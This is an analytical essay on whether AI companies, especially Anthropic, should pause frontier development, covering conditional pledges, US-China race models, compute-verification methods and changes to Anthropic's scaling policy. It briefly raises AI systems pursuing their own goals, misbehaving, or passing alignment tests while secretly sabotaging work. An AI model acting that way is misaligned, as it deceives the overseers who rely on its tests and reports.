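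Alexander and Pace both assume part of the answer in their analogies. Nobody expects a Ukrainian victory to cause human extinction, so Alexander is assuming that the world is safe if the better side wins. In Pace's last example, the doomsday device, nobody is safe whichever company finishes first, and being slightly smarter about safety hardly matters. In his Mexican example, the government has already defeated the cartels, so the citizens no longer have their excuse. Alexander is asking what to do while the cartels are still arming and no government can stop them. Ukraine is the better comparison if a careful company would probably build superintelligence safely, and the doomsday device is the better one if it would probably fail.

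### Promising to stop if everyone else does

A conditional pledge avoids most of this argument, because a company that makes one can keep working until its rivals agree to stop. In March 2026, a group called Stop the AI Race organised a protest outside the offices of major AI companies and demanded that each company promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same.

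Alexander advertised the protest on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In *Open Thread 424*, he reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed in principle to something like the protesters' request, which is why they did not target his company. Anthropic had expressed interest but did not explicitly commit in its new Responsible Scaling Policy. Alexander thought the request was reasonable, but he considered a mutual pause so unlikely that the protests would do more to raise awareness than to bring one about.

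According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came to the protest, most of them earnest men. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US gave a speech, although a promise by companies falls well short of the government-imposed halt PauseAI wants.

Hassabis reportedly went further than Anthropic, but an informal agreement in principle gives outsiders little to hold him to. The agreement doesn't specify what he would stop, how he would check that others had stopped, or whether Google, which owns DeepMind, would let him.

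The campaigners' condition is also extremely hard to meet. If ten companies each had an 80% chance of agreeing and decided independently, all ten would agree only about 11% of the time. There are far more than ten AI companies, and the pledge would fail if even an unimportant one refused. Companies watch each other, so each promise might make the next one easier. Still, a pledge that depended only on the companies near the frontier would be much more likely to take effect.

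Anthropic's June post had that narrower condition. This made it more useful in one way than the pledge the protesters had demanded, because a small developer could not block the pause. But the post stated an expectation, not a promise. In November Amodei called pausing undesirable, so it is unclear whether Anthropic still expects to pause under those conditions.

Under Alexander's reasoning, Anthropic would lose little by turning the expectation into a promise. It would keep its lead, and it could still use the fallback if nobody else agreed. Rivals would also know that they could stop without losing the market to Anthropic. A company that thinks a mutual pause would be harmful has a reason not to make such a promise, but then the behaviour of its competitors can't be its only reason for carrying on.

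### What Anthropic's employees have said

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of frontier companies signed in July, asked for even less than the protesters had. It asked the government to help develop the tools for pacing AI, but did not ask the companies to stop, alone or together. Anthropic endorsed the letter, so it wasn't a staff protest against the leadership.

People on every side of the argument about SURA could support it. Lifland needs a way to verify an agreement with China, and Alexander counts verification technology among the things that make a global pause more likely. Developing the technology doesn't require any company to give up its lead. A signature is therefore weak evidence of whether an employee wants a pause.

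Some of Anthropic's staff have been blunter. Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. Sharma and Monalisa report in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that he said neither company was acting responsibly and that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of his concern.

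Coxon quit, as SURA asks employees to do, while the colleagues who echoed him stayed. They may think, as Alexander does, that people who worry about alignment are most useful inside the company most likely to listen to them. But Coxon's departure is an awkward case for Alexander's argument. He worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so losing him may slow Anthropic down without weakening its alignment research. Yet Plan C also depends on Anthropic staying ahead, which requires people who do pretraining.

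Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing its alignment methods, has been more cautious than Amodei about the technical problem. In November 2025 he wrote on LessWrong that alignment was still hard and unsolved. He thought most current models were fairly well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones because researchers had not yet faced the hardest parts of the problem, such as supervising systems more intelligent than themselves. He was not calling for a halt, but if he is right, the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence that a company could solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

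## Whether rival companies and states would stop

Alexander wants a global pause but doubts it will happen, and Amodei calls one infeasible. If Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors would probably carry on. While Amodei was calling for a slower pace, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But a government that had agreed to an international halt could order every company on its territory to stop. The success of a halt therefore depends mainly on whether the American and Chinese governments would agree to it and keep to it.

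### A worked example

People who think rival companies and states wouldn't stop usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had both stopped. Whether this describes AI depends on how dangerous the technology is.

Two countries each choose to pause or to race. If both pause, each gets 20 points. If only one races and it keeps control of its AI, it gets 100 and the paused rival gets −100, because the rival must then live beside a much stronger power. If both race and control is kept, each gets an average of 0. If control is lost in either case, both countries get −1,000. The chance of losing control is 1.5 times as high when both race as when one does, because two racers cut more corners than one.

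| Chance that a single racer loses control | Your choice | Your average result if the rival pauses | Your average result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | 45 | −75 |
| 5% | Pause | 20 | −145 |
| 10% | Race | −10 | −150 |
| 10% | Pause | 20 | −190 |

The 45, for example, is 95% of 100 minus 5% of 1,000. At a 5% risk, racing is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, racing is still better if the rival races, but pausing is better if the rival pauses. Self-interest alone would then sustain a mutual pause, as long as each country believed the other had stopped.

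A country would not need to be certain that its rival would pause before doing so itself. At a 10% risk, a country that pauses gains 30 points if its rival also pauses and loses 40 if the rival races, so it should pause if it thinks the rival is more than about 57% likely to do the same. At an 8% risk it would need to be about 87% sure, and at 15% only about 11%. Below roughly 7%, it should not pause even if it is certain that its rival will, and above roughly 17%, it should pause even if it knows that its rival is racing.

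Other payoffs would move these thresholds, but beliefs about danger would still determine whether trust and verification can produce a pause. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. A government that agreed with him would race unless somebody stopped it, while one that agreed with MIRI would not want to race at all. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a halt is feasible partly because they disagree about the risk. A pause also requires both governments to see the danger. If one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 5%, the second will race, and the first will race too because it expects the second to.

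### What would move the country that is behind

The example treats the two countries as equals, which the United States and China are not. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race between a leader and a laggard. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Their paper is a preprint that has not been through peer review. It has four parameters:

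- the capability gap (Δ), which is how far the leader is ahead
- the winner's advantage (W), which runs from 0, if winning brings no advantage, to 1, if the winner takes everything
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence (C), measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1
- technological uncertainty (σ), which is how unsure everyone is that superintelligence can be built.

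Roussel and colleagues assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. They took the 15% from surveys of AI researchers.

They find four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both countries pause because both fear a catastrophe more than they want to win. In "Preemption", both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In "Trust", as in the 10% case above, each will pause if it expects the other to. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the other races to overtake it.

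The laggard is usually the harder one to persuade. If the leader has paused, the laggard will pause too when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1.

Here s, the chance that a racer who wins keeps control, is 0.85, and P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) is the leader's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. The formula gives the smallest C at which the laggard joins a pause.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Countries level (Δ = 0) | Leader ahead (Δ = 0.2) |
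|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A country that is behind in the race is more willing to pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be worse, if losing would hurt it less, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. It is less willing the further behind it is. In the first row, racing against a paused leader raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82% for a country level with the leader, but more than triples it, from 12% to 38%, for a country that is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which players could advance one step a round safely or one and a half steps unsafely.

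None of the thresholds in the table is high if losing control means extinction. A government that believed in a 15% chance of extinction would presumably think extinction more than 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, but it might not believe the 15% figure. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, though they concede that competition still dominates. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the national AI safety institutes founded since 2023. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and a government can found an institute without being willing to stop anything.

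The model's assumptions also favor pausing, because a pause removes the whole risk and the country that pauses can still win later. The model includes only two countries, and each decides once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause less likely.

A LessWrong post, *Pause from behind*, argues that the side that is behind in the AI race can sometimes do best by stopping first. If it is likely to lose, its main interest is that the winner doesn't kill everyone, and a leader with nobody chasing it can take more care. This works only if the side that is behind announces its pause credibly and the leader uses the extra time for safety. China has little reason to expect the US government to use the time that way, because that government talks mainly about winning.

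### What inspectors could check

If the governments do come to see the race as dangerous, each will need evidence that the other has stopped. A frontier training run needs a very large building, so Anthropic's remark that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo is true only of small runs. Doing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in three months, an amount some companies had exceeded by 2025, would take roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of full speed. With their cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as some 35,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building and its power lines, and electricity companies know who their largest customers are.

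A run a hundred times smaller would need about 320 chips, which could fit in the basement of an office building. In a little over four years, at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of that size will be enough to train a model as capable as today's frontier models. Monitoring large sites could therefore support a pause of a few years. A longer halt would also need controls on research, as MIRI proposes, and researchers are harder to monitor than large sites.

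Governments could begin by counting chips. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) writes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market and that Taiwan's TSMC dominates manufacturing. Inspectors could compare the manufacturers' records with the chips they find in declared data centres, then search for any that are missing. Smuggled chips would be hard to trace, as would chips China makes for itself, unless it opened its factories to inspection.

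Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips are doing. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions needs much less traffic. Inspectors could limit the connections between chips so that a data centre could serve customers but not train a frontier model. They could also make operators keep logs of their work, and rerun random samples to check that the logs are accurate. Newer training methods make this harder, because models now learn partly by generating enormous numbers of answers and having them scored, which looks a lot like ordinary use. Each government will also worry that the other's inspectors have come to steal its models.

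These methods are unlikely to catch every violation. In the worked example they don't have to, because at a 10% risk each government only needs to think that the other is more likely than not to have stopped. A verification system that catches most large violations could be good enough for governments that are already frightened, though not for those that are only slightly worried.

*The scramble* sketches how an emergency deal might come about. After two to four weeks of hurried bargaining, the United States and China would sign an interim agreement restricting data centres above a certain size, which is the part of a deal that is easiest to check. This would give them about three months to negotiate a better one. Such speed is plausible only if engineers have already built and tested the monitoring equipment. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the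 US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures now.

### What arms control does and does not show

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the precedent that Favaro and Clark cite, is encouraging in one respect, because it shows that distrust alone does not make verification impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, yet they destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their bases and keep watch outside a missile factory. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* similarly uses the example of nuclear weapons to argue that verification would let the United States and China slow AI down without naively trusting each other.

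But the treaty took about six years to negotiate, and the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. It also covered missiles, which have only one use. Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI, because the equipment for making them has ordinary uses and fits in ordinary buildings. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for almost two decades, so a promise to stop training frontier models would be worth little without inspectors.

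Cheating might also bring greater rewards with AI than it did with nuclear weapons, because a hidden training run might produce a decisive advantage, while a few hidden missiles would not have won the Cold War. The LessWrong post *Why I think pause is impossible* argues that rivals cooperate because they expect to deal with each other for years and could punish a cheat later. Since the first country to build superintelligence might be beyond punishment, the post concludes that cooperation can't last.

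The conclusion follows if only punishment by the other side deters cheating. In the worked example, the countries choose once and there is no punishment, yet a mutual pause is stable at a 10% risk because a country that cheats also risks its own destruction. The argument is much stronger when a government expects to keep control of what it builds.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

In September 2026, neither government sounded afraid of its own AI. The day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. A day later, according to an updated version of the article published by KPBS (2026), he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

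Chinese officials objected mainly to what Amodei wrote about China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently asked for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, so China's leaders do not dismiss all concern about AI risk as an American trick.

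Less than two weeks later, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, instead of "AI". In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

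Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi had told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control. The same day, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

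The current American government has very clearly rejected global regulation of AI, which rules out an international halt. Amodei's public argument focuses on authoritarian states that would carry on, but Washington is at least as large an obstacle for now. Xi has not offered to stop either. He wants international cooperation on AI but also promotes open-source models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. A halt would be harder to enforce if those models were near the frontier. Goldstein thinks China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage.

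China may also lack the institutions needed for a halt. In February 2025 it launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the new body mainly represented China abroad and did not appear equipped to test frontier models itself. They also noted that people in China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks and the need for international coordination.

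Within two weeks of trading public insults, the two governments had a warning channel, and within ten weeks they had a statement about military AI. Neither step requires anyone to train fewer models, so both are weak evidence about whether the governments would agree to a halt. But they give officials a place to discuss verification if their leaders become more worried.

### How far ahead the United States is

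The size of the American lead determines how much the United States would risk by slowing down before reaching any agreement with China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, or more than a few months ahead of each other. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Epoch uses public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so the article would add about two months to the estimate.

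Part of China's progress depends on America's. Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones, buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods that others have shown to work. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that training on American outputs cuts that lead by about half, to 6.5 months. This is close to the gap Epoch observed, but the estimate of that reduction rests on little evidence.

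If this is right, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, which would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's author thinks that limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that holding back new releases might even preserve it. The United States could then regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty, which supports Amodei's proposed law.

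ChinaTalk's case is about slowing down. A full stop would be riskier, because China could keep copying until it caught up with the Americans, and only then would it have to advance by itself with far fewer chips. A short pause to find out whether China would respond, as Lifland proposes, is less risky. Two or three months would use up less than half of a seven-month lead, even if China gained a day for every day of the pause. A unilateral pause of several years would almost certainly give China the lead.

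Anthropic wants to extend the American lead over China. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, it argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying American models. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but it is less clear that it would help persuade China to stop.

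### Asking for a pause while tightening chip controls

Amodei's September plan called for both coordination with China and continued chip controls. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to slow down while the Americans secured their lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

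Anthropic answers that a large lead would strengthen its efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests instead that a lead makes the laggard less willing to pause. In the first row of the table above, going from no lead to a lead of 0.2 more than doubles how bad the laggard must think a catastrophe would be before it joins. Chip controls may also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and inspectors could not use foreign manufacturers' records to count the chips it made.

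Recent events support Anthropic a little. On 16 November the US government announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Three days later Xi met Trump anyway and they reached their understanding on military AI. But unlike that agreement, a halt that froze American and Chinese models where they are now would require China to accept second place, possibly for decades.

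A government that wanted a halt could use the controls as an incentive for China to join, offering to relax them once inspectors had confirmed that China had stopped. It could also offer to share the benefits of existing AI. In the model, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the laggard's threshold from 3.6 to 2.2. Amodei wants the controls to preserve the American lead while both countries continue developing AI, which is consistent with pacing. If Anthropic asked for an international halt, it would also have to say what China would get in return.

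## Whether Anthropic's own commitments oblige it to call for a halt

If Anthropic had promised to call for a halt, the difficulty of persuading Washington and Beijing would not release it from that promise. Critics who say the company has broken its word rely mainly on two documents from 2023, a statement of its views on AI safety and the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP sets out the safeguards Anthropic requires of itself before it trains or releases more capable models.

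### The three scenarios of 2023

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic admitted that it didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, lost jobs and shifts in international power. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is "essentially unsolvable" because people cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one.

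Anthropic also wrote that in a pessimistic scenario it would collect evidence that safety techniques do not work and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, it might instead help to concentrate effort on safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime", which is close to what MIRI wants.

In the sentence most useful to critics, Anthropic then wrote that because the signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, it should "always act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

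The more plausible reading of this is that Anthropic has to keep looking for signs of danger and prepare for what it would do if it found them, not that it has to demand a halt until someone proves that AI is safe. Assuming that something may be true is different from assuming that it is true. A doctor who suspects cancer orders a biopsy, but she doesn't start chemotherapy before she has the result. Reading the document as a promise to demand a halt would also make it contradict itself, since Anthropic argued in it that safety researchers need to work with frontier models.

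Amodei has repeatedly rejected a pause since his 2025 interview with John Collison. The simplest explanation is that he thinks we are in the intermediate scenario. His claim that the right choices can make the risks very small closely matches the description of that scenario. If so, he hasn't broken the 2023 commitment, because it requires sounding the alarm only in the pessimistic scenarios.

However, Amodei does need to provide "sufficient evidence" against the most pessimistic scenarios, and here his position is weaker. Anthropic warned in 2023 that these scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody built very powerful AI. The good behaviour of today's models therefore can't rule them out, and neither can the humanlike motives that Amodei sees in those models.

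In 2023, readers asked Anthropic how likely it thought each scenario was. An employee declined to give an official estimate but said the staff's views averaged out to something like equal odds. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the document, another reader thought Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up AI by racing each other, and wrote that even about a 33% chance of a really pessimistic scenario is a lot to accelerate towards.

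Amodei's view that a halt is infeasible is harder to reconcile with the document. Anthropic plans to sound the alarm in a pessimistic scenario, but this would achieve nothing if China would never stop. The plan makes sense only if strong evidence of danger would change what governments are willing to do. That is a reasonable expectation, since a government that thinks it will probably lose control of its own AI has little to gain by racing. But then a halt is infeasible only for now, and Anthropic, which hopes to produce the evidence, could help make it feasible.

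Anthropic can safely wait for clear signs of danger only if they would leave governments enough time to arrange a halt. If a halt took three years to arrange and clear signs appeared only one year before a catastrophe, Anthropic would have to call for the halt two years before it saw them. *Core views on AI safety* doesn't oblige Anthropic to call for a halt today, but a company that took it seriously would be helping to build the means for one, and would have said what evidence would make it ask governments to use them.

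### The promise to pause

The first version of the RSP (Anthropic, 2023) contained a more definite promise. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs, with stronger safeguards required at each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models outstripped its ability to meet the requirements. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement Anthropic wrote after the British government endorsed such policies, called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP and pointed out that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

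Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities at least every three months, and every time its effective computation, which counts better training methods as extra computation, quadrupled. It aimed to set the tests so that they gave warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective computation at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level. If a test gave warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training while it investigated. If the danger was real, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

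In a footnote to the first version, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, in which Anthropic might loosen its rules after consulting governments.

The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. It did so several times. In October 2024, according to Anthropic (2026), the company extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety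 level before building models at the level below. The main promise survived these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What replaced it

Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

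The company still promises to delay in two situations. The conditions are unchanged in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026, version 3.4.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
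| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that it has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
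| Any other situation | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer |

The last row includes the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. A single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from any duty to delay. This case may also be the most likely, because Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other.

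Both duties also depend on what counts as highly capable. In February the test was whether a model could double the speed of AI progress, compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In July Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet the test if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its former speed without AI, and AI doubled it back to that speed, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and has found it difficult to define. Under the old policy, a model could trigger a pause by being useful to someone making a biological weapon.

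The new policy is closer to a conditional pledge than it first appears. If every rival verifiably stopped, Anthropic would have clear evidence that none of them would soon have a highly capable model. Once Anthropic was about to build one itself, the first row would apply, and it would have to delay until it had a convincing argument that it had contained the risk. A company that had made a conditional pledge would have to stop even if it had such an argument.

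### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. It argued in version 3.0 that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

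The second reason is less well known. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, so the people judging the evidence had a reason to find it inconclusive. Anthropic can be more candid about a dangerous model if admitting the danger doesn't force it to stop, but the public gains less from a candid warning if the company then carries on.

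Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for this. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever promised a unilateral pause. One thought it would be strange if a promise to delay "if needed" meant that the company would delay only if others did too.

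Critics felt misled. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded AI companies' safety promises are worthless. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. They also ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

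The 2023 text supports the critics on the most important point. Anthropic had said that rivals' dangerous models would not excuse its own, but version 3.0 allows it to argue that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The emergency exception in the first version was also much too narrow to cover ordinary competition with careless companies. Karnofsky is right that the board had the power to change the policy and did so openly, so Anthropic did not secretly violate a rule in force. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic dropped its promise before it had to act on it.

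The timing makes this worse, because on 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic reported finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old thresholds for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. To its credit, the company published a report on that risk anyway. Outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the policy because the thresholds were badly designed or because it was about to reach them.

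### What the policy still requires Anthropic to advocate

Neither version of the RSP obliges Anthropic to call for an international halt. The old promise covered only what Anthropic itself would do. The 2026 policy, though weaker, contains more about what the company should ask of others.

Anthropic recommends requiring any developer whose AI can automate research to make a strong argument that the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. It thinks outside bodies, not the developers, should ultimately judge these arguments, and it promises to use the recommendations as the "north star" for its public policy work. If no company could make a convincing argument, a government that enforced the recommendation would have to stop all of them. So Anthropic has committed to advocating a rule that could amount to a pause, though the pause would end for each company as soon as it could make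 its case. Amodei's November proposal would give the US government this kind of power.

Another clause applies if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and carries on partly because rivals would create most of that risk anyway. It must then report what it has done to raise public awareness and "encourage appropriate regulatory action". The clause requires only this report and lets Anthropic decide what action is appropriate, though critics could use it to ask why that action isn't a halt. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI development, so Anthropic may soon have to be more specific about what it considers appropriate.

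### What would make Anthropic stop

In November, Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. That amounts to a new promise, with no condition about competitors. It is consistent with the argument for dropping the old promise, because a careful company gains nothing by staying ahead if nobody can build the technology safely.

But the condition is very hard to meet, because someone can believe that safe AI is possible and still expect most attempts to build it to end in disaster. Read literally, Amodei's sentence commits Anthropic to stop only if it decides that safe AI is impossible, which is the pessimistic scenario of 2023. It doesn't cover the near-pessimistic scenario, in which researchers could solve the problem but not before somebody builds superintelligence, even though a halt would be most valuable then. He also promises only that Anthropic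 will stop, not that it will ask anyone else to.

It is unclear what evidence would change Amodei's mind. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign of a pessimistic scenario. But when AI systems misbehaved seriously in 2026, Amodei concluded that companies should slow down and study the misbehaviour. He may be right that researchers can learn a lot from such failures. Still, no result would count against the project if good behaviour is evidence that safe AI is possible and bad behaviour helps researchers learn how to achieve it.

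Anthropic could avoid this by committing itself in advance. For example, it could say that it would stop if a model passed all its alignment tests but was later found to have been sabotaging its work, and six months of retraining failed to fix the problem. The exact conditions matter less than writing them down beforehand. Alexander thinks campaigners for a unilateral stop should say what would end it. If so, it is just as fair to ask Amodei what would lead Anthropic to stop.

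Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and can go ahead. The board and the trust have to approve that decision only if the argument for it relies heavily on what rivals are doing. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. They can publish their criticisms but can't stop the company from going ahead.

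Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal about the risks of Anthropic's models, and at least 200 employees see the complete reports. An embedded evaluator could also contradict the company's account of a test. But Amodei's promise depends on his beliefs, which nobody can audit. If Anthropic's leaders came to believe that AI cannot be built safely, outsiders could not easily find out unless the leaders said so.

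### Whether Anthropic's record supports the promise

Amodei's claim that Anthropic has made commercial sacrifices for its mission has some support. The company trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By its own account, it released Claude to the public only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei has also said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safety and security work could keep up.

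These were real sacrifices, because a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't sell. But all three concern release, and a company can keep training its next model while it holds back the last one, and can use the unreleased model to help. The three decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, and weaker evidence that it would stop building more capable models. The six-week training delay is more relevant to whether it would stop, but that delay was temporary.

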